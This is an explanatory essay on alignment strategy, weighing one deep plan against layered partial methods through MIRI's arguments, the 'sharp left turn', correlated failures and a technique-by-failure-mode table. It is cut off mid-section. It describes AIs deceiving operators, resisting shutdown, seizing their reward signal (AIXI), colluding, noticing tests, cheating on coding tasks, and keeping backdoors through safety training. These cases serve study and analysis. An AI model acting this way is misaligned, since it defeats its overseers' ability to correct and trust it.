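# The case for committing to one deep alignment plan rather than diversifying

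## What does it mean to commit to one deep plan, and who argues for it?

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Researchers have many techniques that make today's systems behave better, but they disagree about whether refining and combining such techniques could ever be enough for an AI that outthinks the people who built it. One camp thinks it could not, and that the eventual solution must include an approach that solves the whole problem. This view leads readily to the advice that researchers should commit to the most promising deep idea instead of spreading their effort over dozens of partial ones.

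The camp's best-known members work at or near the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. *The Problem*, an introduction that MIRI circulated in 2025, describes the task as robustly directing superintelligent AIs at intended objectives. It defines "superintelligent" as substantially better than humans at everything, including science and war. MIRI's research leadership puts the odds of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively.

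Much of this pessimism rests on the first critical try, the first time anyone runs an AI capable of causing irreversible catastrophe. Developers currently improve their systems by trial and error. If a chatbot insults its users, for example, the company retrains it. This method works only if people survive the error. Researchers can experiment for years on weaker systems, but MIRI argues that many problems of superintelligence do not arise naturally in systems weak enough to be safe, so developers would first meet them when mistakes are already permanent. Early evidence can also mislead. The first systems that plot to deceive their evaluators do it badly, so some observers conclude that the behaviour is harmless.

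### Deep plans and broad ones

Michael Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, distinguishes depth-first plans from breadth-first ones. A depth-first plan (a deep plan, for short) lays out a single sequence of steps from today to an aligned superhuman AI. Step 1 works only under some condition A, step 2 only under B and step 3 only under C, so the plan fails if any one condition is false. A breadth-first plan is a set of actions X, Y and Z. X depends on A, Y depends on B but works even if A is false, and Z depends on C but works even if A and B are both false. The broad plan therefore needs only one of the three conditions to hold.

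The broad plan still "works" after two of its three conditions fail only if the one remaining action is enough by itself. An action with a small chance of being enough qualifies. Three measures that each reduce the risk a little do not, even if they rest on unrelated assumptions. Read strictly, then, a breadth-first plan requires several actions that could each be enough alone, which is more demanding than having several helpful techniques.

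Early in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, Dickens says of deep plans, "We need those kinds of plans," but objects to having only one. A company with a single plan (the example is Google's, from April 2025) has little to fall back on if a condition it depends on fails. Dickens wants enough plans that some cover the ways others could go wrong.

John Wentworth's *The Plan* is an example of one researcher's deep plan. Wentworth proposed first to sort out the field's fundamental confusions about agency, and then to build an AI that correctly learns human values and optimises for them. He left the third step unspecified, writing only an ellipsis. He still gave the plan better than even odds of working in time, based on a gut estimate that he had perhaps 10 to 15 years. Committing to a plan like this means spending the next year on its later steps, or on whatever blocks them, instead of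 trying the first steps of three other plans.

### How good the solution has to be

Yudkowsky has been emphatic that an approach that "fully works" need not be perfect. In 2022 he wrote that he would accept a powerful AI that carried out some pivotal engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A task is pivotal, in his sense, if it is large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He did not ask for a proof of safety or for an AI that shares exact human values, and he said he did not care which method was used.

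He also thinks that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting the risk of extinction from near-certainty to anything lower, and that a developer who managed this could probably get it below 5% with only slightly more work.

The essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem* uses a higher standard than the minimal one, under which an AI performs one technologically demanding feat and probably does not kill everyone. The fuller solution it discusses still need not extend to AIs as intelligent as physics allows.

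A complete approach, then, is one that, if it met its own goals, would be enough to keep a superhuman AI from causing catastrophe. It can be ugly and leave a real chance of failure, which answers the objection that nothing in engineering is perfect. But Yudkowsky's standard concerns outcomes, so either one method or twelve together could meet it. The case for a single complete approach therefore needs a further reason to think that twelve partial methods would fail to do so.

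### Solution, laboratory, field

"We need one thing that really works" can mean at least three things. One is that whatever eventually keeps a superhuman AI safe must include at least one complete approach. Another is that a company building such an AI should follow a single plan. A third is that researchers everywhere should back one line of research. People easily confuse these claims, but any of them can be true while the others are false.

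Cleo Nardo, who has proposed combining many half-finished methods in one AI, says safety researchers commonly believe that the adequate solution, if one exists, will look like one thing. Nardo says the same researchers unanimously favour research diversification, in which different people pursue different approaches. These views are compatible, because if the answer is a single method and nobody can tell in advance which, the field finds it by exploring many. Nardo's own proposal is about how to build an AI, not how to organise people. A field could install a dozen methods in the same machine without assigning them to a dozen teams, and vice versa.

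Someone can also favour concentrating on one plan without believing that the field needs a deep solution. In a 2025 post on the alignment blog of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the author doubts that researchers will reach a deep understanding of alignment in time, or would know it if they had. The author still expects that developers can muddle through to a good outcome, and recommends that alignment research aimed at human-level AI should largely prioritise one high-level plan, called Bumpers.

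*What makes a good AI safety plan*, by BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches courses on AI safety, defines a plan as a set of proposed actions that specifies who does what, when, how and why. It adds that a field-level agenda of this kind does not require everyone to do the same thing. A field could therefore agree on a plan to try eight approaches for three years.

A laboratory must eventually build one system with a definite set of safeguards, so it cannot put off commitment indefinitely. Because the field as a whole never has to build anything, it can keep pursuing incompatible approaches for as long as someone funds them.

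### The argument in five steps

The argument for concentrating on one plan, set out below so that each step can be tested, uses two more terms. A partial method is a technique that reduces some alignment failures but that nobody expects to solve the problem alone. The threshold of an approach is the amount of progress below which it gives almost no protection.

1. Failure on the first critical try is final.
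2. Only a complete approach survives the first critical try.
3. Partial methods do not add up to a complete approach.
4. Effort that leaves an approach below its threshold is wasted.
5. Therefore researchers should concentrate their effort on one deep plan.

MIRI asserts the first premise outright. The main dispute is over how abruptly the critical moment arrives. A reader replying to *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* contrasted two scenarios. If a training run of 16 hours could make an AI wildly superhuman with no warning signs, humanity would have no chance. If capability climbs predictably, people could build a chain of AIs in which each one reliably aligns a somewhat stronger successor. The reader thought the evidence favoured the predictable climb. Gradual progress would make most failures recoverable, but there would still be a first critical try, because some AI in the chain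 would be the first that could do irreversible harm. Gradual progress would change how far that AI is beyond anything the developers have already tested, and so how useful their earlier experience is.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, is the fullest source for the second premise. In 2022 he reviewed the field's main proposals, asking whether each would solve what he regards as the hard problem if it succeeded on its own terms. He calls this problem the "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's capabilities begin to generalise to many new domains but its alignment does not. Wentworth's research on whether different minds converge on the same concepts passes the test as a real attempt, even though Soares suspects that its underlying guess is wrong. Eric Drexler's proposal to divide AI into many narrow services fails because, in Soares's view, it tries to avoid the problem.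 The test does not measure how likely an approach is to work, which a researcher choosing where to commit would also need to know.

Soares also calls a solution to the sharp left turn necessary but not sufficient, so by his account someone who solved the hard problem would still lack a complete approach.

The premise that partial methods do not add up to a solution draws on the same survey. Soares complains that one proposal after another assumes the hard problem away. Training an AI to be truthful, for example, presupposes a way to keep it aimed at truthfulness after its abilities increase sharply. A second system that reports what the first one knows would have to keep up with that increase, and somebody would still have to ensure that its reports were honest. This is a reason to doubt each proposal on its own. Whether it is also a reason to doubt all of them combined depends on whether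 they fail for the same reason or for different ones.

The premise that partial work is wasted has the weakest support in what MIRI authors have written. It fits well with Yudkowsky's view that almost all the work comes before the first real drop in risk, since stopping halfway would then achieve very little. But it is hard to reconcile with Soares's milder view of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. He thinks interpretability would solve the hard problem only if three ambitious conditions held, including that the tools still worked on an AI's difficult concepts after the sharp left turn, and he is sceptical of all three. Yet he also says that better tools would leave humanity better placed even if they missed those targets, and he endorses more effort on them.

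Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone. The first three are about what an AI must have in order to be safe, while the conclusion is about how people should spend their working hours. It follows only if we also assume that the available effort is too small to get more than one approach past its threshold, and that somebody can tell which approach deserves that effort. The second assumption is awkward for writers who are so doubtful about every approach on offer.

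### Who draws the conclusion

MIRI authors assert the early premises. People often attribute the last step to them too, but without citing a text that states it, and the most obvious sources do not. In September 2021, a participant in an online discussion asked Yudkowsky how he would reallocate researchers if he could dictate their work. He first answered that he did not know, and he saw no way out through hard work alone.

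Yudkowsky came closer in 2022, when he wrote that worlds that survive have a written plan and that this one has none. He was demanding that somebody have a plan with no gaping holes. It does not follow that every researcher should work on that plan, and he did not say so.

Soares prefaced his survey by endorsing work on a variety of other real problems. He complains that almost nobody works on the hard one, and a field could respond by sending twenty teams at that problem from twenty directions. An older page on Arbital, a site of explanatory articles that Yudkowsky helped to start, is even further from arguing for one deep plan. It is titled *Don't try to solve the entire alignment problem*. A critic defended whole solutions in the comments, objecting that many plausible attacks would look more like solving everything at once than like work on one of the subproblems in MIRI's breakdown.

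As an institution, MIRI now asks mainly for government action. It does not think that gathering everyone into one organisation would be safe either. In a September blog post, MIRI (2025) imagined a single project under tight international controls, with all other frontier development banned, and judged that by far the most likely result was still that everyone dies. MIRI staff also wrote the broadest published plan that Dickens could find, a report on AI governance in which Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher consider four possible futures and how each might end well. Dickens reads their preferred strategy, "Off Switch and Halt", as depending on the fewest conditions and having several ways to succeed.

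Some people have credited MIRI's authors with the opposite view. In a 2023 discussion under *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* (SERI MATS trains alignment researchers), Roman Leventov recalled Yudkowsky and Soares saying something like "we need far more conceptual approaches", but he could not find suitable quotations for that either.

Leventov opposes both a single bet and the call for ever more approaches. In *For alignment we should simultaneously use multiple theories*, he describes researchers, without naming any, who look for the best theory and put their effort into it as the "best bet". He argues that no one theory can capture the whole of human values, so putting 90% of resources into one would probably cover less than spreading them. He recommends that the field back five to seven existing theories, or possibly fewer.

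## Why might many partial methods fail to add up to one that works?

In most of engineering, partial safety measures add up. If twenty safeguards each miss one accident in ten, and their misses are independent, only one accident in 10²⁰ gets past all of them. Engineers call this defence in depth, or the Swiss cheese model, after a stack of slices whose holes rarely line up.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Charlie Steiner, who comments on proposals at the Alignment Forum (a website for alignment research), each deny that partial methods still add up to one that works when the AI is superhuman. They give different reasons, and answering one doesn't answer the others.

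### Seven keys and one hash

Yudkowsky's reason comes from computer security. His 2017 dialogue for MIRI, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, is between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a security professional. Amber wants to protect a file of passwords by hiding it in a special part of the disk. Encrypting the file doesn't solve the problem, because the computer has to decrypt it to check a password, so the key must also be on the machine. Amber suggests hiding the key in a second place, so that a thief would have to steal two things. Coral asks why anyone should stop there, and proposes seven keys in seven places.

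Seven hiding places are little better than two, because the thefts are not independent. An intruder who has read both the encrypted file and a hidden key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and the other keys are on the same disk. The extra keys can even do harm, because each needs its own special code, and a bug in any of that code could expose the disk.

Coral would rather the computer store only a one-way hash of the password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. When someone logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the file gets only the hash, which the login screen will not accept as a password.

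Hashing the password requires fewer assumptions than hiding the seven keys. A machine that can reconstruct the password has, by design, some state in which the password is exposed, and an intruder only has to force the machine into that state. Hiding the keys blocks only the routes that the designer thought of. Hashing removes the state, so the designer no longer has to assume that nobody can read the disk. Coral grants that plenty can still go wrong. For example, a user may choose "password" as a password, or an intruder may read the password from memory just after the user types it.

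Later in the dialogue, somebody who does not understand cryptography invents twenty clever-looking codes and applies them one after another, reasoning that they can't all be breakable. The US National Security Agency gives the result to an intern, who breaks it in an afternoon. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* describes a historical case in which an extra layer backfired. In 1926 the makers of the German Enigma machine added a reflector, which sent each letter back through the wheels for a second round of scrambling. This also meant that no letter could stand for itself, which helped the codebreakers.

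All twenty codes in the intern story are bad. If one of them had been a professional cipher with its own key, the intern would probably have failed, and the other nineteen would only have been a nuisance to the owner. So the story supports the claim that a system needs at least one strong component. It does not support building only one component, let alone working on only one while nobody knows which are strong.

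In MIRI's dialogue, Yudkowsky also endorses using more than one layer of defence, as long as the extra layers don't make the system harder to understand or give an attacker more to attack. Coral would first hash the passwords, then stop outsiders from reading the file in case the hash is secretly broken. Coral would also add a random string to each password before hashing it, to protect users who chose weak ones. Coral objects to relying on several weak defences with no strong one behind them. In the sequel, on what he calls the logistic success curve, Yudkowsky argues that extra effort helps little when a project is still far from succeeding.

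### Rare failures and the search for them

The dialogue also contains a calculation that matters more for AI than the passwords do. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input can receive about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ different inputs, or roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of these make the program misbehave, so that one input in 10²³⁰⁰ is harmful. If a billion random inputs arrive every second, the first harmful one should take about 10²²⁹¹ seconds to appear, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Random testing would almost certainly never find a harmful input, but an intelligent attacker who understands the program may be able to find one.

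This makes average-case reliability a poor guide. A failure rate measures how much of the input space is bad, while a search needs only one bad input that it can reach. Partial methods can improve the failure rate enormously and still leave the search plenty to find. Say a safeguard closes 99.9% of the holes. Failures on random input become a thousand times rarer, but 10⁹⁷ holes remain. Ten such safeguards, each closing 99.9% of what the others left, still leave 10⁷⁰, and it would take 34 of them to bring the expected number below one. (This is somewhat unfair to the safeguards. The holes that remain may be harder to find than the ones that are gone, and no searcher has unlimited time.)

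The search does not have to be hostile. Coral corrects Amber on this point, saying that what matters is that something selects strongly for particular outcomes. Arbital illustrates this with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for a general AI that maximises a numerical reward signal. Hutter imagined that its makers would control the signal and so train the system to do what they wanted. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would receive more reward by seizing control of the signal from its makers. AIXI would do this without malice or malfunction, because it is designed only to maximise the signal.

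An AI that was not looking for holes in its safeguards would put much less pressure on them. Yudkowsky agrees and bases his advice on this. He thinks an AI should never run a search that would hurt people if it succeeded, even when its designers expect the search to fail. The first line of defence is an AI that does not want to cause harm, though a concrete bunker lined with explosives might be a sensible addition.

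MIRI's dialogue gives an example of how this changes a design. Yudkowsky wanted to measure how fast an AI was improving itself, so that it could not do too much unsupervised thinking overnight. The other speaker thought such rapid improvement unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that nobody should have to guess, because the system could suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval. Like the hash, this removes an assumption, in this case that improvement will be slow. If the suspension works, a jump that takes a millisecond is no worse than one that takes a month.

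So if an AI has no interest in getting around its safeguards, a low average failure rate is informative again. But somebody still has to produce that AI, and training is a search through possible systems. A passage in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* explains why this search might produce an adversary that nobody intended. A system that wanted influence would score well in training, because scoring well is a good way to gain influence. The passage leaves open how often training would produce such a system rather than one that simply pursues the goals its developers intended.

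In the comments on Arbital, a critic argued that Yudkowsky was treating two problems as one. In the first, developers optimise a system for some target and regret getting what they asked for. In the second, the system ends up pursuing a different target from the one they chose. The critic accepted that the second problem is real, but saw no argument that it resembles a contest with an intelligent attacker. The reply was that an advanced system with the wrong target may pretend to have the right one, and that developers who have fixed every divergence they noticed still don't know what divergences remain.

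Both have a point, depending on which partial methods are in question. A filter that blocks 99% of attacks soon blocks far fewer, because attackers move to the 1%. A training method that produces a well-meaning AI 99 times out of 100 does not deteriorate like this, because training does not search for the hundredth case. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest against safeguards such as filters and locked rooms, which are placed around an AI that may already want to defeat them. It is much weaker against methods that shape what the AI wants.

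### Capabilities that outrun alignment

Soares thinks most of those methods don't address one central problem, the sharp left turn. If he is right, combining them wouldn't address it either.

Soares described the mechanism in a 2022 post. A learning system can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately from very different tasks, much as one can learn the same arithmetic by counting apples or sheep. Good reasoning therefore acts as an attractor, and a system that gets close to it tends to move the rest of the way. But good reasoning doesn't determine which goals the system uses it for, and nothing pulls the system towards its developers' goals with similar force. Improved reasoning can also undo alignment that seemed to be in place. An AI trained to let people switch it off will, once it reasons well enough, notice that being switched off interferes with nearly everything else it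 might be trying to do.

His model for this is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, but it gave them hunger and a sex drive rather than an explicit wish for descendants. This made little difference while apes could not reason about reproduction. Once their human descendants could, they invented condoms and kept enjoying food and sex instead of adopting reproduction as their goal.

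Soares then imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AIs in video games to pursue objectives stated in English, to let certain characters remove them from the game, and to avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft. It also trains them to answer moral questions correctly. Everything works, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system makes the turn. Training that improved its thinking, such as training not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, carries over well. The training to accept shutdown fails, and the AI starts to deceive its operators when that is useful.

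OpenMind had several partial methods, and each had passed its tests. On Soares's account, twice as many would not have helped, because all the tests took place before the turn and none of the methods addressed what happens during it.

This argument is hard to check. Soares denies that good answers to moral questions are much evidence either way. He admits that most of the warning signs he expects have already appeared, so people who are sceptical now are likely to stay sceptical until it is too late. He calls this an inconvenient property of his view. He says he could change his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined the model, or if AIs passed certain capability thresholds without any turn, though he cannot specify the thresholds in advance and only hopes to recognise them.

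### How Soares sorts the proposals

The sequel is the review already mentioned, Soares's *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. In it, he invents short conversations with the people behind each proposal and warns that he has probably misunderstood some of them.

The truthful AI proposal, which Soares associates with Owen Cotton-Barratt, is to train AIs to be truthful and then ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares compares this with a simpler task, getting an AI to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is just carbon atoms bonded in a particular lattice, yet he thinks nobody knows how to keep an AI aimed even at that after a sharp left turn. Truth is much harder to define. The definition has to cover what the operators believe and which ways of translating an AI's unfamiliar concepts into human ones would count as manipulation.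 So anyone who could build a reliably truthful superhuman AI would already have solved the diamond problem and more. Soares counts the proposal among those that assume the central difficulty away.

A co-author of the truthful AI proposal accepted part of this in the comments, saying that the work was never meant to solve the hard part of alignment. It might still leave society better able to tackle hard problems, and might draw in talented people who would not otherwise think about alignment. The co-author also did not see the hard part clearly, and suspected that attacking it directly now would produce work that later seemed irrelevant. The co-author and the critic therefore agree that the proposal falls outside the central problem, but disagree about whether working outside it is a mistake.

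Soares puts natural abstractions, John Wentworth's line of research, in the other group. Wentworth suspects that useful concepts have a common format that depends on the world and not on the particular mind that learns them. If so, researchers who mastered the format could recognise an AI's concepts even after its thinking had changed drastically, and perhaps choose which of them it should pursue. Soares has doubts about this guess, but he includes the research because identifying an AI's concepts in a way that survives such a change is the first step towards directing its motives.

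In a footnote he gives a rough tally.

| What the approach would do about the sharp left turn | Approaches, by Soares's count |
|---|---|
| Attack part of it (MIRI-supported research) | about 3 |
| Perhaps address it, given far more success than he expects | 1 or 2 |
| Add a little safety if other work solves it | about 2 |
| Assume it away or try to avoid it | 9 or more |

The third row matters most for combining methods. It includes Stuart Armstrong's work on getting AIs to ask for guidance when their training data are ambiguous. Soares calls this a nice extra safeguard for someone who can already point a powerful AI at a chosen goal, but he thinks it reveals little about how to do that. On this view, partial methods multiply a central solution's chance of success, so they add nothing if nobody has a central solution.

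The reasoning is valid if the central problem is real and the methods, even combined, do not address it. The claim that they do not address it rests on one man's judgement of a list he drew up himself. He also writes that he would start to think the odds were favourable if a hundred fairly uncorrelated research programmes were each attacking the problem as directly as Wentworth's, even if he doubted each one individually.

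### Whether the turn will come

One sceptic in Soares's review, an imaginary speaker based loosely on the researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, observes that natural selection never tried to make humans care about their genetic fitness. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about developers who do try, and a small amount of cleverness in training may be enough. Another speaker, based on a conversation with Vivek Hebbar, points out that every training update gives the AI information about what its developers value as well as how to get things done, so with the right objective, more training should improve both. Soares replies that many of an AI's gains will come from sources other than training, just as much of what modern humans can do comes from textbooks rather than their genes.

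Steven Byrnes continued the dispute in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). He expects a sharp left turn but thinks evolution is the wrong comparison. He likens the human genome to the code that runs a training process, and a human lifetime to the training itself. On that comparison, liking ice cream isn't an example of training gone wrong, because people who like ice cream grew up eating it.

Byrnes replaces evolution with a fictional designer called Ev, who builds humans 100,000 years ago and gives them drives that lead to plenty of descendants in the Africa of the time. Ev returns in 2025 to find them taking hormonal birth control and exploring imaginary landscapes in video games. Other writers reply that Ev should be fairly pleased. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace have both argued that humans have not strayed so far from reproduction, because the species is not extinct and most people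 still want children. Byrnes thinks it is impossible to say whether a fictional character would be pleased. His point is that Ev would be surprised, despite having designed every drive.

He attributes the failure to a cycle in which people generate ideas, select the ones that hold up, and build further ideas on those. The cycle works in any subject because experience corrects false beliefs and failed plans, but nothing corrects bad goals in the same way. The cycle also keeps giving people options that nobody had when human drives formed. An AI that ran the whole cycle by itself would keep changing its own circumstances, so its developers could not have tested it in the new ones beforehand.

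The optimists' own slogan, which Byrnes attributes to Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope, is that alignment generalises further than capabilities. People usually find it easier to know what they want than how to get it. For example, someone who doesn't know how to make a super-plague can still firmly oppose making one, and could pass that preference on to an AI long before any AI could make one. Byrnes accepts this for an AI that is robustly motivated to be helpful, or that works under close supervision. But he doubts that the motivation would last through many unsupervised rounds of the cycle, and he leans towards pessimism.

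Byrnes does not think present-day AI systems settle the matter. Early in 2025 he judged that no public AI ran the full cycle to any significant degree. AI systems have since proved long-standing mathematical conjectures, but many of those proofs are in a form that a computer can check. Byrnes treats formal mathematics as an exception because a program can supply perfect judgement from outside, whereas no such program exists for military strategy or moral philosophy.

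In the comments on Byrnes's review, one reader argued that progress would be gradual. Better performance demands so much more computing power, the reader said, that each model should be only modestly better than the last, so alignment techniques that work on one should mostly work on the next. Byrnes answered that he was talking about something other than scale, and gave the example of humans, who went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains they had 100,000 years ago. He thinks a transition of perhaps a couple of years is more likely than a leap within a single training run.

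*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, extends the gradual picture with a worked version of the chain of AIs that align their own successors. Developers train an AI that reliably follows instructions on research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months. They ask it to build a successor that can be trusted with 24-month tasks, and so on. The reply's evidence is that instruction-following already generalises well. Models that learned to follow instructions only when answering questions in English went on to follow them in other languages and in programming.

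This evidence is real, but it concerns changes of subject matter, while Soares's claim is about a change in power, after which an AI has new options and new reasons to resist correction. A critic in the comments also thought that the first link in the chain assumed what was in question, since a trustworthy AI researcher would already be most of a solution. The critic added that Claude still cheated on hour-long programming tasks, and that cheating in alignment research would be much harder to detect. The reply conceded that AIs might scheme against their developers by default. It claimed only that the outcome could go either way, and that the arguments in the book are compatible with a risk of takeover anywhere between 10% and 90%.

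A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a post about the same book, argued that there may be a wide range of capability in which AIs surpass human experts but still could not take over the world alone, and that what happens in that range depends on how people respond. If the range is wide, people can use partial methods on AIs more capable than any expert, see some of them fail, and repair them. Soares's argument gives no reason to expect a bundle of methods to fail under those conditions. Someone who thinks a sharp left turn has an even chance of happening should therefore have less confidence in the bundle without dismissing it.

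### Twenty broken reactors

Steiner's objection applies even if capabilities improve gradually. Steiner was responding to *Towards Hodge-podge Alignment* (Nardo, 2022), which gives an example that combines four methods. The AI runs on an isolated server and can send out only a kilobyte of plain text. It ranks possible actions by an approximate measure of human values, with a penalty for large effects on the world. It then picks at random from the top 1%, because the highest-scoring action may exploit an error in the measure. People inspect a simplified version of its neural network throughout training and use.

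Nardo was not sure that combining the four methods would work, but suspected that it would be safer than using any one of them alone. There are several reasons to try combining methods. If one of twenty methods is reliable but nobody knows which, using all twenty would include it. Even if none is reliable, at least one may stop the failure in any given case. Some methods might also work together when none of them works alone.

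Steiner replied under Nardo's post that the Swiss cheese model assumes a system that already works. An airliner flies unless something interferes, and each safeguard stops some kind of interference. A misaligned AI was never friendly in the first place, so preventing every accident would not make it friendly.

He compared the proposal to designing a fusion reactor by combining the features of twenty designs that do not work. Engineers often combine safety features in reactors, but each feature helps only in a design that takes it into account. One feature may need outside resources while another seals the reactor off. Some of the features were probably bad ideas from the start and could cancel whatever fusion the others promoted. Even where two features would help each other, nobody would notice without careful tuning, which requires understanding what produces fusion.

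The analogy is a good argument against hoping that partial methods will together give an AI the right goals, because right goals, like fusion, are a specific result that rarely comes about by accident. It is weaker against methods with a more modest purpose. Isolating the server and limiting the AI's effects on the world are meant to prevent a catastrophe while the AI does something useful, rather than to make it friendly, and there are far more ways to avoid a catastrophe than to produce fusion. Yudkowsky's own minimal standard from 2022 does not mention friendliness.

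Nardo expects AI to become safer but less competent as developers add methods, and notes that everyone already knows how to build a safe but incompetent AI. Twenty restrictions might produce a machine that is harmless because it can do very little, while a less careful company builds a far more capable one. It is unclear whether any combination of methods would allow enough useful work to justify the risk that remains.

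Nardo would answer this question by testing combinations of methods. The search would include each method on its own, so it would also cover a complete approach if somebody found one. Twenty methods have about a million possible subsets, not counting the different ways to connect the methods in each. The field Nardo imagines has more than 6,000 full-time researchers and developers, who could test all the subsets in about six months at one per person per day. But the experiments would use toy models and simple simulated worlds, and a combination that works there may still fail on an AI capable enough to look for gaps in it.

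## Do different alignment methods fail in the same situations?

In a comment on Nardo's 2022 proposal, John Wentworth objected that most alignment ideas fail in roughly the same cases and for roughly the same reasons. He mainly blamed the difficulties of controlling which goals an AI acquires in training, which Yudkowsky covers in one section of *List of Lethalities*, his 2022 catalogue of the ways he expects alignment to go wrong.

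A combination of methods could still succeed if one of them handled the hard cases, but the others would add nothing in those cases. Nardo hoped that twenty methods, none of them reliable, would seldom all fail at once. This is possible only if they fail in different situations.

### Five methods and a common cause

Suppose a developer has five methods for catching dangerous behaviour in an AI, and each misses 30% of cases. If the misses are independent, about 0.24% of cases (0.3⁵) get past all five.

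Now suppose that in 10% of cases a common cause defeats all five. Perhaps the AI has worked out that it is in a test, and all five methods depend on watching how it behaves. In the other 90% of cases the methods miss independently, as before. The combined miss rate is then

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 10.2%.

The stack's miss rate is now about 42 times higher, which makes it worse than a single method that misses 5% of cases. Adding five more methods with the same weakness would only lower the rate to 10.0%, and adding even more would not bring it below that.

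Each method alone also misses 37% of cases in this version instead of 30%, but that has little effect on the combined result. If the methods improve on the ordinary cases until each again misses 30% overall, the five together still miss just over 10%.

A developer who checked the methods two at a time could easily miss the problem, because the methods would look suitably diverse. The correlation between the failures of any two is only about 0.19, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always fail together.

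### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2026, first circulated in October 2025), Dung and Mai try to work out how much the failures of real alignment techniques overlap. They favour defence in depth over what they call the unitary model, the search for one extremely dependable technique, because they doubt that any single technique can be reliable enough when failure would be catastrophic. But they point out that defence in depth depends on techniques failing independently, since ten techniques that always fail together protect no better than one.

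One of their seven techniques is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train a chatbot, in which people rate an AI's answers and training favours the answers they like. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another AI rates the answers, guided by written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger AI, in the hope that the AI will outperform its supervisor. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into pieces for weaker AIs, and developers then train a stronger AI on the combined result. Representation engineering finds the patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them. Scientist AI, a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, would explain observations and answer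 questions but pursue no goals of its own.

Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They chose seven failure modes from a critical reading of the literature and considered whether each applies to each of seven techniques, reasoning from how the technique works. Human feedback, for example, fails at very high capability because people can no longer tell whether the AI's statements are true, but it isn't vulnerable to collusion between AIs because it involves only one AI. Debate should work with AIs that are cleverer than the judge, but only up to a point, just as gorillas could not judge a debate between humans in any format.

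| Condition | Techniques that may fail under it, according to Dung and Mai's table |
|---|---|
| Developers refuse the cost or the loss of performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification (debate unclear) |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate (Scientist AI unclear) |
| Strong deceptive tendencies appear early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
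| AIs collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate (Scientist AI unclear) |
| Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging a piece of work is no easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

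Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap and fit easily into how companies already train their models. The table also shows little difference between them. Every condition that threatens human feedback threatens the other two as well, so a company that combined all three would still face all five conditions it faced with human feedback alone.

Scientist AI, iterated amplification and representation engineering have the fewest weaknesses. However, Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and amplification needs a person to break down every task. Representation engineering has neither drawback, and Dung and Mai think that it complements debate. Debate should expose a deceptive AI, which representation engineering might not, while representation engineering works under several conditions in which debate fails.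 Their table lists bad generalisation as a weakness of representation engineering, but their discussion omits it. If the table is right, debate and representation engineering still share the most widespread weakness.

There are other slips of this kind. Dung and Mai's table doesn't list deception or collusion as weaknesses of iterated amplification, but they write in the text that AIs working on different subtasks may be prone to both. Counting both would raise its weaknesses from two to four. So the table's broad grouping deserves more trust than any single cell.

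The larger limitation is that the marks in the table don't show how often a technique fails. Two techniques that are both vulnerable to early deception might each fail in 5% of such cases or in 95%, and they might fail in the same cases or in different ones. Nobody can calculate a figure like the 10% in the five-method example from these marks. The cost condition also differs from the others because it describes a technique that developers never install. Adding a second layer to catch what the first misses doesn't reduce the cost of the first.

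Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and expect experiments to revise it. It covers only techniques that act through training and design. They left out monitoring, safety evaluations and government controls, which they consider promising additions to these techniques because they work so differently. Their discouraging result therefore applies to methods whose failures one would expect to overlap.

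In one experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave a model a backdoor, a hidden habit of misbehaving whenever a certain trigger appeared in its instructions. The backdoor could remain even after a combination of human feedback, further training on examples of good behaviour, and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the model misbehave and train it on them.

### Programmers who never spoke to each other

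Software engineers have much better data on shared failures. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs every version on each input and takes the majority answer. The promised gain in reliability depended on the assumption that people who work separately make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

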